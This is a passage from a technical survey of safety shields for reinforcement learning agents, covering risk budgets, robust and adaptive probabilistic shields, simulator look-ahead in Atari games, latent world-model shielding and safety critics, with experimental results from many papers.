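Their proof uses an example like this. A coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a harmless door and a deadly one. The risk limit is 50%. An agent that would take the deadly door in only one of the rooms dies half the time, which meets the limit. An agent that would take it in both rooms always dies. When an agent in the left room reaches for the deadly door, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the deadly door in either room, it interferes with an acceptable agent, and if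 it blocks neither, it lets the agent that would take both die.

The gap also appears in experiments. Heck and colleagues tested a shield that limits how far the risk of each action may exceed the lowest risk available. In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, this shield blocked no actions, and a reward-seeking agent reached a bad state with probability 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

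### Spending a risk budget

One remedy is to keep a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each risk by the probability of getting that far. In the four-step chain, the first B uses up the whole 10%. A second B would add 0.9 × 10% = 9%, so the shield blocks it. Heck and colleagues call this shield "optimistic" because it assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not follow. It never blocks an agent that meets the limit, but it fails in the two rooms, where each deadly door contributes 0.5 × 100% = 50%. That is just within the limit, so the shield allows both. The "pessimistic" version assumes the worst about the other paths and guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

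The better alternative builds a shield from examples of the agent's behaviour. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the agent's choices one by one and admits each only if the worst agent that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. In the two rooms, it admits whichever deadly door it considers first and refuses the other. The order matters because admitting a useless risk early may prevent it from admitting a useful one later.

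In a drone task with a risk limit of 20%, an unshielded reward-seeking agent had a 24% probability of crashing. A shield for absolute safety allowed only about 21% of the agent's choices. A shield that Heck and colleagues built from recorded behaviour allowed about 66% and used the full 20% risk allowance, and one that grew while the agent was running allowed 54%. The growing shield adds new choices only between episodes, because updating it mid-episode could break the guarantee. On models with up to 87,000 states, the shields used less than 500 MB of memory and handled at least 700 queries per second.

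Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining risk budget part of the state. An agent in state s with budget q chooses an action a and also decides how much budget q(s′) it will have in each possible next state. Two conditions apply:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q, and q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

β(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of harm from s′, which is 1 for an unsafe state. In the four-step chain, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it takes B, the unsafe outcome uses up 0.1 × 1, so the budget for continuing is zero and only A remains. If it takes A, it keeps the full 0.1.

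In the two rooms, the agent has to divide the budget before the coin toss. It can plan to take the deadly door on the left or the one on the right, but the budget is too small for both. This gets around the impossibility result because the agent commits in advance to what it may do on each path. However, it makes the state larger and gives the agent a more complicated action to learn.

The budget method needs an upper bound on β. Repeating the recursion for xₕ gives values that approach the true risk from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. The method therefore uses an algorithm that bounds the true value from both sides and narrows the gap. The tests covered grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a Pacman game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents met the risk limit throughout training and earned more reward than two constrained learning methods,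 one of them Lagrangian. They learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents in most tasks. They took much longer in two bridge-crossing tasks, because the direct route crossed lava and they had to find a detour.

### When the probabilities are unknown

All these calculations need exact transition probabilities, which engineers rarely have. They can estimate the probabilities from data, but if an action has gone well in all 100 trials, the obvious estimate of its risk is zero, and a shield built on that estimate will treat the action as harmless.

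*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range. Each range is a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate which probabilities are compatible with a given number of successes and failures. After 100 trials without a crash, the 95% interval for the crash probability extends to 3.6%. The confidence level has to cover all the intervals in the model at once, so each one is wider. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, the upper end after the same 100 trials rises to about 10%, and bringing it below 1% takes roughly 1,050 crash-free trials.

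The ranges turn the calculation into a game again. The agent chooses an action, and an adversary chooses the most harmful probabilities within the ranges. The lowest risk the agent can guarantee from a harmless state is

β(s) = minₐ max Σ P(s′) β(s′)

where the maximum is over all distributions P that the data allow for action a in state s. The shield then hands out a risk budget as before, using the worst-case probabilities.

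If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that the shield allows meets the risk limit during and after training. The shield's guarantee therefore holds with the confidence level chosen for the ranges, which is 95% in the experiments. The researchers prove, under some further conditions, that the best return available under the shield approaches the best return of any safe policy as the number of samples grows.

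The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The researchers need a simulator in which they can try every action in every state as often as they like, although it only has to reproduce the parts of the environment that matter for safety. They also need to know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have. Without this knowledge, no number of samples could prove that a transition never happens.

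The experiments used two versions each of a streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the risk limit when samples were few. The robust shields met the limit but earned less until they had more data. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The safety tests used only 15 episodes for each of three training runs. That is too few to measure a risk of a few per cent, so the main support for the robust shields is the proof.

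*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses no such simulator. Its agent starts every episode from the same state and gathers data only by acting. The transition graph is known, but the probabilities are not. While the agent learns by Q-learning, the program counts how often each action leads to each result. Every 1,000 episodes, it calculates new ranges for the probabilities and builds a new shield from them.

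In the standard setting, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. A robust version uses the worst probabilities in each range, and an optimistic version uses the best. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

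A robust shield blocks untried actions as well as those that have proved risky. It can keep blocking an untried action indefinitely, because the range never narrows if the agent never tries the action. The agent therefore ignores the shield in 5% of its steps and chooses at random from all actions. In two of the five environments, the agent missed better routes when it had to explore within the shield. Because of these random steps, the method cannot guarantee safety during training, when the agent may be causing real damage. The standard method for calculating the ranges also has no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

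The results, averaged over 100 runs, are mixed. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99.2% for an unshielded agent. The final policy earned a reward of 8.3, while an agent whose shield used the true probabilities was about as safe and earned 19.9. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the nominal limit of 5%. The researchers explain that the agent had settled early on a mediocre route, which then looked safer than the alternatives because the data on it were better.

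They also varied the horizon. In their "crossroads" task, the agent picks one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping at each step.

| Horizon (steps) | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
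| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step horizon was no better than one with a 6-step horizon, because neither stopped the agent from choosing the risky road. Near the gravity well, each increase in the horizon improved safety but reduced reward somewhat. The horizon therefore needs to be at least as long as the agent's longest commitment, but a longer one may leave the agent little reward to earn.

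### What software can automate

Until recently, users had to write much of the code connecting a probabilistic shield to a learning agent. Tempest, a program that computes such shields, ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to process by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, introduces TempestPy, a Python library for Tempest. The user supplies a model in the PRISM language (a notation for probabilistic systems), a safety property and a threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state and wraps a standard learning environment in a shield that either masks unsafe actions or replaces them.

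The user still has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. Minigrid Safe, a collection of grid worlds released with the library, removes both tasks for its own environments. These can contain slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat and other moving characters. The software generates the PRISM model for each world automatically, so the model matches the environment by construction. If there are hostile characters, the model is a game with both chance and an opponent, and Tempest can now calculate reliable worst-case risks for such games.

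In a demonstration beside a lava field, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping on certain tiles. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept it at a distance from the lava, and it fell in only a few times during training. TempestPy evaluates each action separately, so unless the threshold is zero, risks can add up as they do in the four-step chain.

### Scale and the correctness of the model

The number of states grows quickly with the number of objects. If we describe the robot by its position along 10 m of corridor, to the nearest centimetre, and its speed up to 2 m/s, in steps of 1 cm/s, there are about 200,000 states. Adding a person described just as finely gives 200,000 × 200,000, or 40 billion, states. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. TempestPy lists every state individually, which restricts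 it to small models.

Leaving out details that are irrelevant to safety can make the model much smaller. In Pacman, each coin is either still there or gone, so every additional coin doubles the number of states, but coins don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. Jansen and colleagues left out such details in Pacman and a warehouse task, and their safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. This doesn't help when the safety problem involves many moving objects. Methods from control theory can also work with continuous positions and speeds without dividing them into cells.

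More computing power cannot correct a wrong model. If the valve of the water tank lets in 2.5 litres per second instead of 2, opening it at level 93 may add 7.5 litres and make the tank overflow. In the safety game, this leads to the "paradise" state, which counts as a win for the agent, so the proof remains valid even though the tank overflows. Engineers can guard against such errors by assuming a wider range of inflow than they expect. A shield that assumes an inflow of up to 3 litres per second would prevent this overflow, but it would have to forbid opening the valve above level 90 instead of 93.

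## Labelling actions by looking ahead in a simulator

An environment may have too many states to label in advance, but the agent only needs labels for the actions it can take now. A shield with access to a simulator can compute these labels on demand. Heck and colleagues call this online shielding, in which the shield evaluates actions up to a finite look-ahead horizon.

The simulator must be able to start from a copy of the current state, advance one step when given an action, and report whether the new state is unsafe. The shield tries an action in the copy, checks the result, then restores the copy and tries another action, all before the next real decision is due. The simulator is a local oracle because it checks only states the agent can reach within the horizon. Engineers don't have to specify the states or transition probabilities, because a physics engine or game emulator already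 contains the rules.

### Searching for a safe sequence

Suppose the simulator is deterministic and the horizon is H steps. The shield can then check a proposed action as follows:

1. Copy the current state into the simulator and apply the action.
2. If the new state is unsafe, label the action "unsafe".
3. Otherwise, try sequences of H − 1 further actions. As soon as one of them avoids every unsafe state, label the proposed action "safe".
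4. If all the sequences lead to harm, label the action "unsafe".

One safe sequence is enough because the agent can choose to follow it. A shield that required every sequence to be safe would stop the robot in the corridor as soon as any sequence could take it to the wall.

The label "unsafe" means that harm will follow within H steps whatever the agent does, so with an accurate simulator this method never blocks a safe action. The label "safe" is weaker, because it means only that the agent can avoid harm for H steps. For example, the robot can no longer stop in time when it is 1.9 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. After 15 steps of full braking, it is still 2.5 cm from the wall and moving at 0.5 m/s, and it hits the wall in the 16th step. A 15-step search therefore labels braking "safe" even though a crash is already unavoidable. A three-step search wrongly labels braking "safe" even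 at 0.56 m, from where the robot would hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s. To rule out a crash at 2 m/s, the search has to cover all 20 steps that the robot needs to stop.

The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the search, because n actions give up to n^H sequences of H steps. An Atari game has 18 actions, which gives 5,832 sequences of three steps and about 3.6 trillion of ten. Even the robot, with three actions, has about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps. These are worst cases, since the search stops at the first safe sequence, but the worst case arises exactly when the agent is in danger.

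### Simulating a backup policy

The robot doesn't need to search billions of sequences, because nothing it can do in the corridor is safer than full braking. The second method uses this kind of knowledge:

1. Copy the current state into the simulator and apply the proposed action.
2. Follow the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. Label the action "safe" if no harm occurs and the simulation ends in a state where the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as the robot standing still. Otherwise, label it "unsafe".

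This takes one simulated path per action. If the simulator is accurate, a "safe" label also holds beyond the horizon, because the shield has already simulated a path to safety after each approved action. If it rejects the agent's next proposal, it can follow that path. The only other requirement is that the backup policy would succeed from the starting state.

An "unsafe" label proves only that this particular backup policy fails. If the obstacle were a narrow pillar instead of a wall, the robot might be able to steer around it from 1.9 m. A shield whose backup policy only brakes would still block every action at that distance, and would already have blocked the action that led there.

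A short horizon can also make the shield block safe actions here. At 2 m/s the robot can't stop within 15 steps, so a shield with N = 15 would block that speed even in an empty corridor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) confirms this for a version of the method that allows for uncertainty in the predictions. The choice of N does not affect its safety proof, but a small N can make the shield more conservative. A shield that drops the final condition and checks only that the backup policy avoids harm for N steps loses this protection, so it can approve doomed states as well as block safe actions.

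The quality of the backup policy can matter more than the horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shield on Hopper, a simulated robot that must hop forward without falling. Their backup policy was a simple linear controller, and they could verify only a small set of states in which it keeps the robot upright. The robot never fell and collected the full reward for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot.

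The simulator can also help choose a better replacement action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* proposes a shield that intervenes when a simulation shows that the agent's course becomes unsafe within N steps. The shield then simulates the alternative actions, along with its own later interventions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

### Trained agents in Atari games

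In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) applied the search method to trained agents. An Atari emulator suits the method well because it is deterministic, its state fits into 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, and its predictions are exact, since the emulator is itself the environment.

The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. These ranged from easy ones, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault, to ones that required nearly perfect play, such as bowling a strike every time. They tested seven agents, trained with five well-known algorithms, from 30 starting positions per game. An agent counted as satisfying a property only if all 30 runs were safe. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for all agents. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but none satisfied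 half of the properties.

The paper's formal definition and algorithm require an action to have just one safe continuation, as in the search described above, although the introduction suggests that all continuations must be safe. The shield first simulates what the agent would do, so in most states it has to check only one path. If that path leads to harm, the shield backtracks and tries others, then executes the agent's highest-ranked action that begins a safe path. If it finds no safe path, it allows the agent's original choice.

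Giacobbe and colleagues report that a look-ahead of three steps repaired all the violated properties they considered simple. In Assault, for example, the agent can prevent overheating by not firing in the last frame before it happens. Their main experiments used five steps and two of the agents. With or without the shield, one agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the other agent violated 21. The shield can correct mistakes made just before a violation, but not bad plans that lead to one much later. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that decided the outcome, which is too far ahead for any practical search to cover.

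These experiments did not involve exploration, and they relied on running the emulator alongside the game. A robot in a building has no exact emulator of its surroundings, and an engineered simulator will differ from the real robot. A later section examines these differences.

### Learning the simulator from experience

An agent can instead learn a simulator while it explores. This learned simulator, called a world model, is a neural network trained to predict what follows an action. The world models used for shielding belong to the Dreamer family of learning algorithms. In these, an encoder compresses each camera image into a latent, a short list of numbers, and a recurrent network keeps track of earlier images and actions. The corridor robot would need this memory because a single image does not show its speed.

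Another network predicts the next latent from this memory and the chosen action. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the latent that the encoder computes when the next image arrives. Once the predictions are good enough, a program can simulate many steps without images by feeding each predicted latent back into the model. To use the model for shielding, researchers add an output that predicts whether a latent represents an unsafe state. This output learns from labels that the agent receives for the states it actually visits.

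*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced this method as latent shielding. The shield simulates 10 or 20 possible futures from the current latent state, each beginning with the proposed action and continuing with the agent's policy plus some random noise. If more than about 15% of these futures contain an unsafe state, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none does, it takes a random action.

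A newly initialised model has not yet learned which states are dangerous, so it might label every state "unsafe". The shield would then block the exploration that could correct the model. He et al. therefore start training with the shield off. In their grid world, the shield stayed off for ten episodes, then ran in every third episode, later in every second one, and in every episode after episode 30.

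The experiments compared latent shielding with no shield and with a shield that searched the true simulator. In the grid world, the agent received images and had to avoid red squares, in either a fixed layout or generated ones. In the other task, a car had to stop close to the edge of a cliff, with controls that stuck 10% or 50% of the time. The table gives averages over five trained agents.

| Task | Measure | No shield | Latent shield | True simulator |
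|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Violations in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| | Violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Generated grids | Violations in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| | Violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Cliff, 10% sticking | Violations in training | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| | Violations per test episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, 50% sticking | Violations in training | 158 | 92 | 80 |
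| | Violations per test episode | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

In the generated grids, latent shielding made the finished agent much safer but hardly reduced the harm done during training. The reduction of about 8% is small compared with the variation between runs. Shielding with the true simulator prevented all violations in the grids, so much of the remaining harm came from having to learn the model. However, the agent shielded by the true simulator learned a world model that predicted the environment less well. He et al. suggest that one reason may be that this agent never entered an unsafe state, so its model had no examples of unsafe states to learn from.

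The look-ahead was also short, at two steps in the grids and six at the cliff. The agent trained on simulated sequences of 15 steps, and later papers mistakenly give that length as the horizon of latent shielding.

### Estimating risk from sampled futures

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extended the method to Atari games. Its shield simulates 512 futures in the world model and estimates the risk from the share that contain a violation. If the risk is too high, a backup policy takes over. The agent learns this policy by minimising predicted violations in the world model.

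The simulated futures follow the agent's task policy, which it trains to earn reward, rather than the backup policy. Unlike the methods above, this one therefore estimates how likely harm is if the agent stays in control. Suppose the corridor robot has learned to drive fast but not to brake. In 15 steps at 2 m/s it covers 3 m, so the shield would intervene 3 m from the wall, although the robot could safely wait until it was just over 2 m away. Intervening early gives the backup policy more room, but the shield doesn't check whether the backup policy will succeed, and early in training it may fail.

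How many futures are enough? If the shield draws m futures from a perfect model, its estimate is within ε of the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In the experiments, the permitted risk was 10% and ε was 0.09. To allow for sampling error, the shield accepted an action only if at least 99% of the futures were safe, meaning that at most five of the 512 were unsafe. With a perfect model, the chance of an error larger than ε would be at most 0.05%. The margin causes some false refusals. An earlier version of the work, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), points out that the margin could be applied in the other direction. With these numbers, the shield would then accept an action if at least 81% of the futures were safe, and would make more false acceptances instead.

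A learned model adds its own error, which can grow with every simulated step. The 2023 theorem allows for this by requiring four times as many samples and limiting the model's error per step to ε/n, where n is the horizon. This error is the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any event. For ε = 0.09 and 30 steps, the limit is 0.3%. Even if the Atari models had met this limit, the formula would give only about 75% confidence with 512 samples, and 95% would take about 911. Goodall and Belardinelli themselves call the assumption about the model's error strong. Their theorem shows how the settings affect the risk, but it does not prove that the Atari agents were safe.

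Because errors accumulate, the shield simulates only 15 steps and uses critics, which are networks that estimate future cost from a given state, to extend its lookahead to 30. Each violation has a cost C, discounted by γ for each step before it, so a violation at step 30 has a discounted cost of γ²⁹C and an earlier one has a higher cost. The shield adds the costs predicted for the 15 simulated steps to the critic's estimate for later steps. If the total is below γ²⁹C, the shield treats the next 30 steps as safe. Two critics make separate estimates, and the shield uses the lower one to reduce false refusals.

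For the robot at 1.9 m, a critic could rate being 2.5 cm from the wall at 0.5 m/s as badly as a crash. But it has to learn to do this from crashes or from a world model that predicts them correctly.

The table gives the number of violations during 10 million steps of training in five games. All three agents use DreamerV3, a world-model algorithm.

| Game | No protection | Lagrangian penalty | Shield |
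|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% compared with no protection, but it still allowed more than 10,000 in every game, which would be far too many for a machine that can break. The comparison also uses only one training run per agent and game. In Enduro, two older algorithms without a world model or a shield caused fewer violations than the shielded agent. With the shield, the agent's best score tripled in Assault and rose from 4,860 to 145,550 in Seaquest, probably because avoiding harm helps a player score in these games.

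Reward and safety conflict more often in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, found that the original method gave erratic results there. They suspect that chattering was the cause, because the shortest path could lead through a hazard. They therefore also trained the task policy to avoid predicted violations. In the easiest task, three versions of this approach averaged between 9,354 and 13,937 violations over five runs, compared with 24,996 for a Lagrangian agent, and earned slightly less reward. In two harder tasks, the shielded agents had 41% to 60% fewer violations but earned clearly less reward within the same training time.

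### Checking whether a rescue is possible

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) returns to the backup method. Its shield simulates the proposed action followed by a learned backup policy, so it no longer blocks an action merely because the agent might do something harmful later. To keep the risk over a whole episode within ε, the shield accepts an action at step t only if the risk of harm under the backup policy is below εₜ, where the limits εₜ sum to at most ε.

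In the proof, t is the last step at which the shield accepts one of the agent's own actions. From then on the backup policy is in control, and the risk is below εₜ. The risk from the earlier steps is at most the sum of their limits, so the total stays within ε. This bound holds for any task policy, as long as the backup policy is good enough at the start and the shield estimates the risks correctly.

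Small risks are hard to estimate by sampling. If an episode has 1,000 steps and a total risk limit of 5%, an equal split allows only 0.005% per step. To confirm a risk that low with 95% confidence, the shield would need about 60,000 simulated futures with no violations. *RECREG* suggests a running risk budget instead, in which each step uses up only its immediate risk. The recovery-based shield tested on Hopper calculates the spread of possible states with formulas instead of sampling.

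The proofs for learned models also assume that looking ahead a fixed number of steps, the horizon, is enough to reveal any action that exceeds its risk limit. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that many real dangers fit this assumption, since a car that can no longer stop will soon crash and a submarine that fails to surface will run out of oxygen. If the right horizon is unknown, they suggest lengthening it until the agent is safe enough, but in a real environment this would mean learning from accidents that the horizon was too short.

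*RECREG* handles conflicts between agent and shield by giving blocked actions a value of zero. Since all rewards in the proof are zero or more, the agent has no reason to prefer a blocked action. In Seaquest, over five runs, the new method earned more reward than both the 2023 shield and a Lagrangian agent while keeping violations low. The experiments used two sets of rules. One largely described good play, and even an unprotected agent rarely broke it. The other required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

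Robot control policies increasingly include a model that predicts video, and a safety check can use those predictions instead of a separately trained simulator. In *WAtcher* (2026), a robot arm's policy predicts the images that would follow a candidate action, and a small additional network evaluates them before the robot moves. This did about 2.5 points better than a separately trained world model in each of two comparisons.

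Other researchers try to extend the short horizon. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) offers safety guarantees without a time limit for systems with continuous states and unknown dynamics. Earlier shields for such systems could often guarantee safety for only a single step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, from November 2026, judges whole courses of action, called options, instead of single steps. It trains a critic on one-step safety estimates to predict how likely an option is to finish without harm, rather than simulating the option. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than a one-step shield did, with equal task performance.

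## Classifiers that predict which actions are unsafe

Looking ahead in a simulator takes many steps of computation for each action. A trained neural network can label an action safe or unsafe in a single pass, without a simulator at run time. It learns from examples that each contain a state, usually an action, and a label recording whether harm followed. It can then predict labels for states and actions it was not trained on.

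A plain classifier directly predicts whether an action is unsafe. A safety critic estimates the probability that harm will occur at some point after the action, and the shield compares this estimate with a threshold. Both need examples of failure, so an agent that starts without any must first fail itself or get examples from another source.

### Simulated collisions

A classifier can learn from failures in a practice environment, where they do no damage. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent practise at a 60% exploration rate for 4,000 episodes on a 10×10 grid with one moving obstacle. They labelled a state "unsafe" if the agent collided within the next two steps. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to predict this label from the directions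 the agent and the obstacle were facing and the distance between them.

The agent next learned new tasks on three 15×15 grids. Whenever the classifier flagged a state, a fixed backup policy took over and either waited or moved out of the obstacle's path. The share of training episodes that ended in a collision fell from 13–29% to 3–6% with Q-learning and from 9–17% to 1–3% with SARSA, depending on the grid. Total reward rose in every case. Some of the gain may come from the backup policy itself, because only that policy could wait.

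The classifier was correct about 92% of the time, but its labels are based on what a mostly random agent did. If the agent walked into the obstacle, the state before the collision is labeled unsafe even if turning would have avoided it.

### Safety critics

A critic can learn about dangerous states even if the labels cover only unsafe ones. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with this recursion:

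Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here, I(s) is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. An unsafe state has the value 1 and ends the episode. The value of any other state is the discount factor γ times the average of the values that may follow. As in Q-learning, information about a crash gradually spreads back to the decisions that led to it.

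As with simulated futures, the result depends on the policy assumed to act afterwards, here the one that chooses a′. When the corridor robot is 3 m from the wall, holding a speed of 2 m/s for one more step is harmless if it then brakes but leads to a crash if it never does. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all of an agent's past behaviour, including its reckless early attempts, would be too pessimistic about cautious actions. They therefore trained the critic on episodes in which it was already restricting the policy.

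Discounting can also make a shield accept an action that is certain to end in a crash. If the robot holds its speed at 2.1 m and then brakes as hard as it can, it still hits the wall on the 17th step. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of holding speed is 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 would accept it. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared this kind of critic with the exact solution for a simple moving object and found that the accuracy of the critic's labels depended heavily on the threshold.

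In the 2020 experiments, the shield drew several actions from the policy, discarded those whose predicted risk was above the threshold, and chose among the rest according to the policy's preferences. If none passed, it took the least risky one. In a task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, an agent with a threshold of 0.2 crossed the bridge, while one with a threshold of 0.05 took the longer route around the pits.

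The agents first practised an easier task in which failures were acceptable. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 m/s, then had to reach 0.4 m/s. With a critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and a robot without one fell about three times as often. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, the agent with the critic dropped the cube least often, but an unprotected agent became better at the task. These failure rates exclude the practice phase, when the agents had the failures that the critic learned from.

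### Assuming the best later action

A critic can avoid depending on the agent's later behaviour by assuming that the agent will always take the safest action. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, did this by combining a safety reward with ordinary Q-learning, which already takes the maximum over the next actions. The reward is between 0 and 1 while the agent is unharmed and increases with its distance from the unsafe region. Entering that region at step t brings a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which grows with t to cancel discounting. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is always worth −10 when discounted back to the start of the episode, while the safe rewards before it add up to less than 10. A perfectly trained critic would therefore give positive values to states in the safe set and negative values to dangerous ones, so the threshold would be zero. The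 filter accepts an action whose value is above the threshold and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value.

Sue and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal crossed a forbidden circle. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
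| Lagrangian penalty | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |
| Filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter earned the highest return of the three methods without violations. It also protected policies that had not trained with it. Three of the four tested had no violations, and the fourth was safe in 98.8% of episodes. These figures describe agents after training, and the paper does not report how many violations occurred while the critic was learning.

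In practice, the researchers set the threshold above zero, choosing 67.38 for the car after a search. They also tested the filter on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats wires inside it. The critic learned in a simulator that was built from recorded movements and had a typical error of about 15°. The task was to keep the limb within 30° of vertical. The filter succeeded on a fixed sequence of movements, but only with a threshold of 90, which made it very conservative.

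### Failing first

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that has no model, simulator or earlier data. Their method, ADVICE, lets the agent run without a shield for the first 1,000 episodes. In most of the tests, a simulated car relied on distance readings to reach a goal or press a button, and a collision ended the episode.

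ADVICE labels an action "unsafe" if it leads directly to a collision, and "safe" if it reaches the goal or is the first action of an episode. It leaves out all other actions. A neural network called a contrastive autoencoder then compresses each state and action into a latent vector. Training moves the vectors of examples with the same label closer together and those with different labels further apart, while keeping enough information to reconstruct the input.

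To check a new action, the shield finds the five stored examples with the most similar latents and accepts the action if enough of them are safe. The required number starts at four, but can rise to five after an unusual run of collisions and fall to three when collisions become rarer. If the shield rejects the action, it checks a grid of alternatives and executes the accepted one with the highest expected reward. If it accepts none of them, it executes the original action.

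Once the shield was running, ADVICE reduced collisions by about half compared with other safe-learning methods, including a Lagrangian agent and a conservative safety critic. A simpler shield that only memorised fatal state-action pairs never intervened, because the agent never came close enough to matching one across more than 30 measurements. The ADVICE agent earned less reward because it took longer routes, but the gap nearly disappeared when episodes could last twice as long.

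However, the main graphs start counting at episode 1,000, so they leave out the collisions the shield learned from. Starting the shield after 500 episodes avoids some of those collisions, but the shield then has less to learn from and prevents fewer collisions later. Bethell and colleagues point out that an earlier method needed about 10,000 episodes before it became useful. The finished shield is also not reliable enough for fragile machines. In one set of tests with random obstacles, collisions averaged between 50 and 58 over 1,000 episodes, depending on the settings.

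The labels are also a weakness. For the corridor robot, holding speed at 2.1 m would get no label because the collision comes much later. Braking just before impact would be labeled unsafe, although it is the best action left. The shield may still reject earlier actions that resemble those labeled unsafe, but the labels contain no direct information about stopping distance. A critic would propagate the collision risk back through the intervening steps.

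### Earlier logs

Learning from past failures can reduce how often a new agent fails. When researchers moved a trained ADVICE shield to a similar task, it more than halved the number of collisions over 1,000 episodes. Recovery RL trains a critic and a backup policy on stored data before the agent starts to learn. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) note in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that this data must include violations.

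Robot logs often contain no collisions. According to *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), people who collect data by remote control may stop recording or intervene when a collision is imminent, which leaves only safe trajectories. When logs do contain collisions, the learning algorithm has to treat them differently from successes. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that mixing the two can make a policy too cautious or bias it towards unsafe behaviour.

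### Labels from an exact calculation

An exact method can label an action as dangerous without anyone carrying it out. Even if the method is too slow to run on a robot, or needs a map the robot lacks, it can produce training data in advance. *Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Toufighi, Bui and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for a small wheeled robot with a camera.

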